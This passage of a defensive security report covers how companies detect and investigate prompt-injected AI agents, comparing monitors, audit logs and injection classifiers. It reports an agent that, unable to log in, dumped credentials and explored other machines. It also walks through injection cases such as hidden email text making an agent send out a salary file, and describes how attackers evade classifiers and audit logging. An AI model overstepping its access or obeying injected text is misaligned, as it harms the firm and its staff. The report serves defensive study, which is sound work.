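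The most common true alerts involved credentials that employees or their agents had accidentally shared outside the company. ADR found hundreds, in 26 categories. These alerts were clearly valuable to Uber, but they are weak evidence that security teams need to judge an agent's purpose. Uber later began to block such leaks with a much simpler program that looks for text resembling a password or key, without assessing anyone's intent. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real.

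Hu and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production" and credit the model companies' investment in preventing it. This is not a reliable count, because it leaves out any injections that ADR missed. Either way, ten months of use provide little evidence that ADR can catch a hijacked agent outside a test.

One incident in the slides is better evidence for judging whole sessions. An agent couldn't log in because a certificate had expired, and it should have asked the user to log in again. Instead, it dumped credentials, found SSH keys and started exploring other development machines. No attacker was involved, and the sequence looks wrong mainly because the original request was so simple. But ordinary endpoint monitoring also raised alerts, so the company didn't need to read the agent's prompts to notice the problem.

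### Whether agents have a stable normal

Exabeam's approach doesn't require working out an agent's purpose, but it does need a reliable record of the agent's normal behaviour. According to its white paper, a baseline usually takes about 14 days to form, and some rules need as many as 28. Agents that exist for only a few hours never get one, which Exabeam calls a "known gap". An agent that uses several credentials appears as several unrelated accounts, each with part of its history. Exabeam recommends giving long-lived agents their own user identities where possible, so this approach also needs good account management first.

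Exabeam also says in the white paper that two runs of the same workflow can take completely different steps. It presents this as a weakness of fixed rules, but it is equally a problem for detection that relies on a baseline.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the problem by giving 19 tasks to six models, ten times each. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan compared the order in which the agent called its tools:

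similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence)

If one run calls search, read and send, and another calls search, read, read and send, they differ by one edit, so their similarity is 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments, such as the search terms or the text of a message, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69, which fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. The tasks were small and simulated, and the models are now old. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found variation over 8,000 runs, with models averaging between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences for the same input.

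Agents behave fairly consistently, but mostly in ways that don't help detect data theft. At the example firm, an honest task and a theft can both consist of a search, a read and a message, differing only in the arguments (which file the agent opened and who received the message). A detector based on the order of tools would find nothing unusual, while one based on arguments has to allow for a lot of harmless variation.

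Tests on attacks support this. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) found that detectors restricted to tool names, response lengths and a code derived from the arguments reached an AUC of about 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that read the arguments and responses exceeded 0.89. Zavrak also found that putting the same tasks in the training and test data raised the AUC by up to 0.26, because detectors learned which tools belonged to which task.

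A baseline is more plausible for an agent with one narrow job. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records where each argument of an action came from, such as the user's request or an outsider's email, and learns which patterns are normal from past legitimate runs. A list of familiar values from trusted sources settles some unclear actions, and a language model compares the rest with the user's request. On two benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. It is meant for agents with a specific use, such as an email assistant, not general-purpose ones. Blocking 5% of harmless runs would still interrupt about 500 sessions a day at the example firm.

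Even a narrow agent's normal behaviour can change suddenly when the company rewrites its prompt or the supplier replaces its model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that an old baseline can then cause false alarms or, worse, false confidence. It proposes suspending the agent until new test runs have produced another baseline. That is reasonable for an agent that approves payments, but if all 1,000 of the firm's agents use the same model, one model update would suspend them all.

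Sharif (2026), who works for a security company, suggests a less drastic approach in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, a draft proposal. Companies would cryptographically sign a record of every change to an agent's model or code, so that a sudden shift in behaviour without such a record would raise an alarm. Analysts could use the record to see why behaviour changed, but they would still have to decide whether the new behaviour is safe, because an attack that coincided with an update could easily be mistaken for part of it.

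Attackers can also change the baseline slowly, by making an agent do slightly more each week until a theft looks normal. Sharif proposes comparing each agent's last 24 hours with its last 90 days, and with other agents that do the same job. Comparing it with other agents would also help with new and short-lived agents, which have no history. It would work poorly if many agents changed together, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days.

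Security teams have tried to detect abnormal behaviour for decades, with mixed results. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) favoured this approach for new threats, but noted that human-written descriptions of known attacks have often worked better.

### Independent tests of session detectors

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on both approaches. In the 11 earlier evaluations it reviews, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, far more than a company would expect. Only one of the 11 tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

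Abbasi and colleagues then trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. The AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than chance. The detectors had partly learned how the researchers produced the training data. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions in AgentDrift but only 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has the same weakness, since a rule that looks for five fixed phrases identifies its attacks almost perfectly. ADR's perfect detection rate on AgentDojo may therefore be less impressive than it seems.

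New tools also made detection less reliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid about half of the tool names from detectors that relied on them, the detectors lost their advantage over simpler ones. With all the names hidden, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Companies often add tools to their agents, so a detector that works well at first might overwhelm analysts with false alerts months later.

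A monitor that compared actions with the request did much better on unfamiliar data. AlignmentCheck, a component of Meta's LlamaFirewall, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo without training and obtained an AUC of 0.93. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the figure may be optimistic. It is still the best support for Uber's approach from outside Uber, because comparing actions with the request doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour in earlier sessions.

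Most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would still be false alarms. Using an open model, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would catch 18 and also flag about 170 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, nearly one alert in three would be real on AgentDojo, but only about one in eighteen on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues advise companies to check a detector's alarm threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

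Comparing actions with a request also works only if the request is clear enough. ADR's sensor began with coding agents, whose users typically type what they want. Many of the example firm's tasks would begin with an email or a schedule, and an instruction such as "deal with today's messages" could justify almost any search or reply. If a supplier asked for a competitor's prices, as in the earlier example, the monitor would have to recognise one improper answer among many legitimate ones. A patient thief could also take one document per session, each for a plausible reason, and a detector that judges sessions separately would not connect them.

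## Do the logs show who caused an action?

A monitor can compare an agent's actions with the request it was given only if the company has recorded both. Likewise, a token that names the employee and the agent helps an investigator only if the file store logs both names. A refused tool call is a useful clue only if someone can find out what led to it.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, sorts actions into four groups by origin: the user directly instructed the action, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent began it unprompted, or the origin can't be determined. If an agent emails a salary file to a stranger, a security team also has to consider whether an outsider's text caused the action, and rule out a thief using the employee's login.

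### The fields an investigator needs

To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs a record of each step, from the event that started the task to the place where the data went. Such records can differ greatly, even between two Microsoft products. The Copilot audit log comes as standard, and Microsoft documents its common fields. In its specification for Agent 365, a newer product for managing agents, Microsoft asks developers to send far more.

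| What the record should contain | Copilot audit log | Agent 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | The prompt's ID, without its text | The request's text and, optionally, whether a person, an agent or an event started the task |
| User | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | ID, name and version | ID and name |
| Model and version | Both | Model name |
| Content read and its source | Names and locations of files and emails | The text that each tool returned |
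| Tool call and arguments | Plugin name | Tool name and arguments |
| Data returned | The response's ID, without its text | The full tool result |
| Destination | No separate field | Server address; an email's recipient would be in the arguments |
| Shared session identifier | Message IDs | Conversation ID and, optionally, a session ID |

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result has coverage without fidelity. The Copilot audit log also mostly has coverage without fidelity.

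*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* adds permissions to the list. A log needs to record what allowed an action as well as which agents took part. Otherwise, an investigator at the example firm might not be able to tell, months later, whether an agent had permission to open the salary folder when it did.

Agent 365 collects most of what an investigator needs, but analysts can't yet query the most useful fields (tool arguments, tool results and request text) through Microsoft's main hunting tool. They therefore couldn't use it to search every session for an attacker's email address. A completed field may also contain no useful information. For example, Microsoft tells developers to enter a placeholder such as 0.0.0.0 when a scheduled task has no caller address.

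Microsoft counts all interactions in one Outlook email thread as one session, so a single session identifier could cover several unrelated tasks if the thread runs for weeks.

### Microsoft's investigator playbook

In June 2026, Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigating incidents that involve Copilot and its Azure AI services. Microsoft describes the method as a sequence:

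1. Scope: establish who used the AI system, when, and through which service.
2. Context: find out which files, emails and other resources it used, and whether that was expected.
3. Signal: consider alerts about prompt injection, unusual use or exposed credentials in light of the first two steps.

This order makes sense because an alert is hard to interpret on its own. At the example firm, an alert about a possible injection is urgent if the agent has just opened the payroll folder, but it can wait if the agent has read only the canteen menu.

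TechInformed reports the playbook's more specific tests. One checks the audit log for a flag that marks a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules. The playbook treats this flag as a sign of a possible attempt, not a confirmed attack. A separate flag marks injected instructions in a file or email that Copilot read. The suspect may differ between the two, because the first flag concerns the user's prompt and the second concerns content that someone else may have written. The log doesn't contain the text that set off either flag, so an analyst has to find it elsewhere to check whether the flag was correct.

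Another test treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as an outlier worth checking. The playbook warns that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce similar numbers. The test also measures how often someone uses Copilot, which is a poor guide to how much Copilot has read. A Copilot audit record typically covers one prompt and its response, and can list many files. With one record for each of its ten daily sessions, an agent at the example firm could read 1,000 documents without approaching the threshold. If each document counted as an event instead, the same agent would average 125 events an hour over an eight-hour day, and every agent would be an outlier.

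For Azure AI, the playbook links an alert that a credential appeared in a model's response to any instance of someone listing access keys or changing a deployment within an hour of the alert. A match can suggest that a thief used the credential, although an administrator might list keys in the same hour for ordinary reasons. The test would also miss a thief who waited two hours, so the playbook is right to say that companies must deal with an exposed credential even without a match.

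The playbook also includes a search for agents that people can use without logging in. If an outsider misuses one of these agents, the investigator may not be able to complete the first step, because the log doesn't contain a user's identity.

### Missing and late records

An investigator has to know whether a missing record means that nothing happened. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by the security training company Pistachio, describes a flaw that the company came across in July 2025. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log didn't show that Copilot had opened the file. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it by August 18, but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. The website Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) also reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw. For dates before the fix, a file's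 absence from the log isn't evidence that Copilot never read it.

This flaw matters especially for prompt injection, because whether the record was complete depended on how Copilot presented its answer, and an attacker's text might be able to influence that.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found in August 2025 that the audit log for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, omitted four kinds of administrative change (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off its detailed conversation log and publish the new version without leaving a record. They could then question the agent anonymously from outside, also without leaving a record, because Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for logged-in users.

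Microsoft fixed all four by early October, and Datadog confirmed the fix. But in November, Datadog found that changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging were missing from the logs again. Logging of both was still unreliable when Datadog published its findings in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Agent 365 can lose records too. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*, the service accepts the data, returns a success code and then discards it if nobody in the firm has been assigned the right licence. The firm could guard against this by running a harmless test task every day and checking that each step reaches the log.

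Records that do arrive may be late. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for core services such as email and file storage, but guarantees no maximum. A Microsoft training page gives a range of 30 minutes to 24 hours. *Control 1.21 — Adversarial Input Logging*, a practitioner's guide for financial firms, also warns of delays of up to 24 hours and says a dashboard that relies on this log alone shouldn't be called "real-time". At Hugging Face, records that took a day to arrive would have come after the agents had gained administrative access.

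### One injected task in thin and full logs

At 9:00, an employee at the example firm asks an agent to deal with the morning's messages. Two minutes later, the agent sends the salary file to an outside address.

An investigator with records like those in the Copilot audit log would find an interaction under the employee's name, the agent's ID, and a list of resources that included twelve emails and the salary file. The mail server would have a separate record of the outgoing message. These records are enough to identify the leaked file and start limiting the damage. But if no detector raised a flag, the cause could be an employee who asked for the file to go out, an agent that misunderstood an honest request, an instruction hidden in an email, or a thief using the employee's account. Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include a time for each file, so the investigator might not know whether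 the agent opened the salary file before or after reading the emails.

Full logs would contain this sequence:

1. 9:00:00: The employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages.
2. 9:00:05: The agent reads twelve emails. The seventh, from an outsider, contains hidden text that asks for salary data and gives an address.
3. 9:00:20: The agent searches the firm's files for salaries.
4. 9:00:24: The agent opens the salary file, and the log keeps the text it received.
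5. 9:02:00: The agent sends the file to the address in the seventh email.

The employee's request mentions neither salaries nor the address, and both first appear in the seventh email. This is strong evidence of injection, but it doesn't clear the employee, who could have sent that email from a private account to steal the file and blame an outsider. The investigator would need evidence from outside the agent's logs to rule that out.

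The firm could also repeat the task in a sandbox, with and without the seventh email. If the agent sent the file in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email was almost certainly the cause. The firm can do this only if it has kept the request, the emails and the exact version of the agent and model. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* points out that even a complete set of inputs doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because a model's choices vary.

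*Control 1.21* works through a similar invented case, in which hidden text in a PDF makes Copilot draft an email that lists a firm's biggest clients. An employee notices the draft and reports it within five minutes. The guide lists 13 items of evidence to preserve and tells investigators to get the prompt and response from other security tools because the audit log doesn't contain them.

### Whether existing telemetry is enough

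Microsoft says its playbook uses "telemetry already available" and that investigators can use it to establish what happened and whether the activity was normal. Much of this telemetry costs extra or needs setting up. TechInformed lists four Microsoft security products that the playbook depends on. The table of Copilot activity also needs a connector, which Microsoft released as a public preview. An administrator has to turn on the connector, and the customer pays for the data it brings in. Logs of non-Microsoft AI applications also cost extra.

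Microsoft's playbook directs investigators to tools other than the audit log for the text of prompts and responses, but those tools may not have it. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit log contains only an ID for the transcript, and Microsoft says that a second product "attempts to retrieve" the text. Microsoft's descriptions also conflict, since one Microsoft community post lists prompt content among the data in the audit log. Before an incident, a company should check what it can retrieve.

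*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to keep more in the logs. It describes a program that traces a suspicious action, such as a deleted file, back to the text that caused it. Once someone has found the action, the program takes the section of the log since the user's last request. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which content led to which tool call. The program then marks the calls that don't fit the request and follows them back to the first piece of outside content.

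Yao and colleagues tested the program on 600 successful attacks, mixed with the records of 9,000 harmless tool calls. In about 94% of cases, it found the exact line where the malicious text entered. In a smaller test of 100 attacks, they replaced the links drawn from the agent's reasoning with time order. Accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of the attack's steps it recovered fell from 90% to 59%.

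The reasoning links therefore help, but the program still found most entry points without them. Neither version resembles the Copilot audit log, because both had the user's request and full tool records. Keeping the request isn't enough by itself. When Yao and colleagues had a model judge directly whether each action fitted the request, without the program's structured rules, accuracy fell to 64%. They attribute the drop to requests often being vague.

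The program's task was also easier than an investigator's would be. Someone had already identified the suspicious action, all 600 logs contained a successful injection, and the attackers couldn't alter the logs. A real agent's transcript may be less trustworthy, as the Hugging Face case showed.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the records of 64 actions from a simulated bank and asked where a particular value, such as an account number, had appeared earlier. Adding the agent's explanation of its own actions to the tool log didn't improve the answers. One model's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and the other's from 64 to 63.

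Another question was which earlier record the agent had cited as the basis for its action. The agents cited records by short labels such as "in-3", and in 28 cases nobody could answer properly without a table that matched labels to records. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of those cases. It happened to be right in 22, but the evidence it had didn't support any of them. With the table, it gave 24 supported answers. A simple matching program made no errors with or without the table.

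Companies increasingly use language models to investigate alerts, and a model may identify the right email as the source of an attack even when the evidence doesn't establish it. A manager who reads the finding can't tell it from a well-supported one. Identifiers that link each action to the records behind it are easy to keep and may be more useful than an agent's explanation.

On this evidence, existing metadata can show which account and agent were involved and what they may have exposed, provided that the records arrive. To tell an injected action from one the employee wanted, a company also needs the request, the content the agent read, and the arguments of its tool calls. The agent's reasoning is also useful, perhaps more so for prevention. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that intent often appears in an agent's reasoning before it affects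 any outside action, which would give a monitor time to intervene.

### Where to collect the records

A company can collect these records on the device where an agent runs, at a gateway between agents and their tools, or inside the agent's application.

A sensor on the device, such as ADR's, can combine the agent's local records with data on the files and network connections the agent used. This works for a coding agent on an engineer's laptop but not for an assistant that runs in a supplier's cloud. The security company LevelBlue describes device monitoring as a baseline for AI services that don't have their own connection to Microsoft's tools.

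A gateway can record the arguments and results of every tool call that any supplier's agent makes through it. A misled agent can't edit those records unless it breaks into the gateway. But a gateway doesn't normally receive the employee's request or the model's reasoning, and it can't record calls that bypass it.

The application has the most complete information, including the request, everything in the model's context and any reasoning that the model's supplier exposes. But the company depends on developers to record this information properly, and an attacker who takes over the application can falsify the record.

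The example firm would do best to record requests in the application and tool calls at a gateway, using the same session identifier for both. If the application records a harmless search but the gateway records an email to a stranger, the mismatch alone is reason to investigate. Agent 365 supports part of this by labeling each tool call to show whether the application's software kit, a gateway or the tool's server recorded it.

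### The privacy cost

Full logs contain a lot that employees would not want their employer to read, such as requests for help wording a complaint about a manager or explaining a medical absence. The logs also copy the documents that agents read. If the firm stored 20 kilobytes of text for each of its million daily reads, the logs would grow by 20 gigabytes a day and reach 3.6 terabytes over 180 days. This is cheap to store, but it would include salary files, contracts and any passwords the agents came across, so a thief who got into the logs would have little need to attack the agents.

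Software makers differ on whether to log the text of prompts by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for recording what software does, leaves it out unless someone opts in. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes the absence of prompts from Microsoft's audit log as a deliberate choice. Agent 365 requires the text of the request, although Microsoft's developer guide includes a setting that suppresses it.

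A company can keep the evidence while limiting access to the text and avoiding unnecessary copies. The audit log could contain only identifiers, with the text in a separate store that investigators can open only for a named incident and with a second person's approval. For internal files, the company could record which version the agent read instead of making another copy. It should keep outsiders' emails and web pages in full, because they are the most likely sources of injected instructions and a web page's owner can later change or delete it.

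Deleting text early also protects employees, but some attacks take weeks to have an effect. Yao and colleagues tried their program on 45 attacks in which malicious text entered an agent's stored data in one session and affected the agent in a later one. The program found the source in more than 85% of them, but only because records of the earlier session still existed. Microsoft's standard retention period of 180 days would cover most such delays, but a company that deleted prompts after a week would lose the evidence.

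### A blind test of investigators

Neither Yao's experiment nor Yun's involved human investigators. A fair test would simulate a company and stage incidents that all end with the same step, such as sending a salary file to an outside address. The incidents would be split equally among four causes: a request from the employee, a mistake by the agent, an instruction injected through an email, and a thief using the employee's login.

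Investigators who didn't know the cause would receive one of three sets of evidence: metadata alone, metadata plus requests and tool records, or all of these plus the agent's reasoning. They would name the cause and cite the records that supported their answer, or say they couldn't tell. The organisers would count lucky guesses separately, as Yun and colleagues did, and measure how long each investigation took and how much private text the investigator opened. Some incidents should include late records and falsified reasoning, as real incidents do.

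A small test of this kind could settle the main dispute. If investigators were right half the time with metadata and 80% of the time with requests and tool records, about 40 independent judgements in each group would probably reveal the difference. The value of the agents' reasoning would be harder to establish, because if it raised accuracy only from 80% to 85%, the test would need about 900 judgements in each group. A company could reasonably start keeping requests and tool records after the smaller test, and wait for better evidence before storing every agent's reasoning.

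## Can a prompt injection attempt be recognised?

Software might be able to recognise prompt injection attempts even if the flaw they exploit in language models is permanent, as the NCSC's David C suspects. A company that could detect injected text as it arrived would rarely need to work out afterwards how its data was stolen.

### The case for a filter

Many injection attempts are crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. The researchers checked 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of these, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. The attempts also rarely worked. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections,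 the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

A phrase filter takes little compute, and about half of its matches were real injections, a high precision for such a rare event. In the archive that supplied most of the pages, about 17 pages per million matched, and about eight of those contained a real injection. If the example firm's documents resembled those pages, its million reads a day would produce about 17 alerts, which one analyst could check in a morning.

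But a search for known phrases finds only attacks that use them. It would miss an injection worded as a polite request to attach the latest price list. The study therefore shows that crude attempts are common, but it doesn't establish that most attempts are crude. Many of the injections also had purposes other than theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and another 3,000 were meant to identify bots.

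Criminals are becoming more interested in prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Better tools will probably make crudely worded injections less common.

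A filter is also useful when an attack fails. Nakibly (2025), in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks*, notes that a determined attacker keeps rewording a prompt after the first failure. Microsoft's Defender therefore raises an alert when an attempt against Copilot comes from a user, network address or session that already looks risky. If the injection is in a shared file, Defender also identifies the file. The user is then probably the victim, and disabling their account would leave the file in place for the next reader. At the example firm, analysts could use one recognised email to search the other 999 agents' mailboxes for the same sender or text.

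### Four kinds of detection

Detectors differ mainly in what they examine.

| Method | Input | Decision rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | One document or tool result | Flag it if its score exceeds a threshold | Text that resembles known attacks | New forms of attack, and requests that read like ordinary business |
| Diversion test | A document plus a check question, or the model's task before and after reading | Flag it if the model fails the check or its task changes | Unfamiliar wording that takes over the model | Text that leaves the check intact or slightly extends the existing task |
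| Tool-call check | The user's request, the content read and the proposed call | Flag the call if only outside content explains it | Actions that nobody at the company wanted | Harmful actions that the request could justify |
| Log rule | The events in a session | Flag the session if certain events occur in order | Theft by a known route, whatever the wording | Theft by an unlisted route, or spread over several sessions |

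### Classifiers that score incoming text

A classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which to block the text or raise an alert. EchoLeak got past the classifier Microsoft was using to protect Copilot.

The most informative recent evaluation, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), tested fifteen classifiers on the results that agents' tools return. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo without a language model, which produced results certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. The same method worked on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. For comparison, Liu used BIPIA, an older benchmark that plants attacks in emails, tables and code.

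The table gives results for seven of the classifiers. To measure recall, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of harmless items. The column on blocked tasks uses each classifier's default threshold and counts harmless AgentDojo tasks that would have lost at least one tool result.

| Classifier | Harmless tasks blocked | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
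|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose the top-ranked detector on BIPIA would get PIGuard, which was nearly useless on AgentDojo. The correlation between the detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. PIGuard also gave its highest possible score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change.

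Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the instructions gave it no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks after training on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sets checked.

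Detection also depended on the attacker's aim. BIPIA includes injections that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other method caught more than 39%. AgentDojo's attacks are mostly explicit orders addressed to the model, which are easier to recognise. This is another reason not to give much weight to ADR's perfect recall on AgentDojo.

Even a detector with good test results could produce mostly false alerts at the scale of a company. At the example firm, a false-positive rate of 1% on a million reads a day would produce 10,000 false alerts daily. If eight of those reads contained injections, as in Khodayari's sample, Horizon-Labs would catch six or seven of them at the recall it achieved on AgentDojo, and fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real.

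Stricter thresholds reduce false alerts, but the benchmarks are too small to show by how much. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,872 harmless tool results at its default setting. Its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.16%, or 1,600 false alerts a day, by the same calculation as for ADR's harmless tasks. Its recall of about 61% on both agent benchmarks was measured at the looser 1% threshold, so it would probably catch fewer injections at the default.

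Detectors may be especially prone to flagging security teams' own documents by mistake. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble them. One detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on ordinary test data, yet it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts drawn from public collections. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of those prompts.

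Shire and Kim then added harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Their test was deliberately hard, so the firm is unlikely to lose a third of its mail, but it will probably see false alarms on messages that discuss attacks, such as a warning from its own security team.

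Liu and Shire and Kim used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. As Liu notes, recall on such attacks is an upper bound, because an attacker who knows the detector can look for text that it misses.

### Testing whether the model has been diverted

A diversion test examines a text's effect on a model rather than how the text looks. In one version, software gives a model the suspicious document along with a test instruction, such as to repeat a random code and do nothing else. If the model returns the code, the document probably hasn't diverted it. Otherwise, the software flags the document. Because the test relies on the model's vulnerability to injection, it can detect attacks that don't resemble earlier ones.

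An attacker can respond with text that lets the checking model answer the check question but later misleads the agent. For example, the text might take effect only if the model has an email tool, which the checking model lacks. Developers can train a detector against such tricks. Liu describes one called DataSentinel, whose developers fine-tuned its model in a contest with attacks designed to evade it.

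Another version compares the model's task before and after it reads the document. Developers can ask the model to state its task both times or look for a change in its internal activity. If an agent is summarising a contract and its next goal is to find salary data, the change is obvious. But an office assistant often has to take new tasks from what it reads. An employee who asks it to "deal with today's messages" wants it to do tasks that appear only in the messages, and a test that flags every new task would stop most of that work.

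Both versions can also be expensive. A check question needs an extra model call for each document, which would mean a million extra calls a day at the example firm. The firm could save money by testing only text from outsiders.

### Tracing a tool call to its cause

A tool-call check runs when the agent proposes a tool call. It compares the call with the user's request and with the content the agent has read to determine which of them explains it. In the salary theft from the previous section, a simple program could detect that the recipient's address came from a stranger's email, but judging whether the user's request justified opening the salary file would probably require a language model.

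A tool call can be legitimate even when it uses a value from an outside source. When an agent replies to a new customer, it takes the address from the customer's email, and when it prepares a payment, it takes the account number from the supplier's invoice. A rule that blocked every outside value would stop ordinary work. The check therefore has to decide which outside values are allowed under a request, which is hard when the request is vague.

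AlignmentCheck, the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, works in this way and did well on unfamiliar data, although most of its alerts would still be false. In a related approach, Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and one tool result, and asked each model to judge whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifier did.

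One of these models caught 69% of BIPIA's passive code attacks but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The difference may be due to Liu's instructions, which were about actions. A company that uses a model as a judge should write instructions that cover the harms it cares about and test the model on each one.

Extra information can also make a detector miss more attacks. Sheltron accepts the user's request as an additional input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request raised its AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. A buyer who compared only AUCs would therefore have chosen the setting that catches fewer attacks at that false-positive rate.

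### Joining events in the logs

A log rule doesn't read the injected text at all. It looks for the sequence of events that a theft requires, such as this one:

```
for each session:
    A = the agent reads content that an outsider could have written
    B = the agent opens sensitive data that the task did not need
    C = the agent sends a message to a destination
        that the firm has not used in the past 90 days

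    if A happens, then B, then C:
        raise an urgent alert

    if 3 or more tool calls fail after A:
        raise a probing alert
```

Each event is common on its own. Suppose that, of the firm's 10,000 sessions a day, 3,000 include event A, 200 include B and 500 include C. If the events were independent, only about three sessions a day would include all three. In practice the events tend to occur together, because an employee who deals with new clients may do all three in one morning, so the true number would be higher.

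The table applies the rule to two sessions. In the harmless one, an employee asks an agent to answer a new supplier's question about a draft contract. In the hostile one, a variation on the salary theft, the employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages, and the file store blocks the agent's first attempts to find salary data.

| Stage | Harmless session | Hostile session |
|---|---|---|
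| Outside content | The agent reads the supplier's email: A | The agent reads twelve emails, one with hidden instructions: A |
| Failed calls | It mistypes a file name once | The file store refuses it access to three salary folders: probing alert |
| Sensitive data | It opens the draft contract, which is sensitive but which the task needs: not B | It finds a copy of the salary file in a shared folder and opens it: B |
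| Message | It replies to the supplier at a new address: C | It sends the file to a new address: C |
| Result | No alert | Urgent alert |

Failed calls are useful because an outside attacker often doesn't know which tools the agent has or where the data is. In this example, they also give the firm a warning before the data leaves. However, failed calls also have harmless causes, such as expired tokens and deleted files. An attacker could also spread failures across many agents, so the firm would then have to count them by who sent the content.

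The words "that the task did not need" make the rule hard to apply, because someone has to decide what each task needs. If an agent has a narrow job, the firm could list the folders it needs in advance. An assistant that handles any message would need a model to judge each task, with the same weaknesses as a tool-call check. The rule would also miss the earlier example, in which a supplier asks for a competitor's prices, if the firm's list allowed that agent to open every contract.

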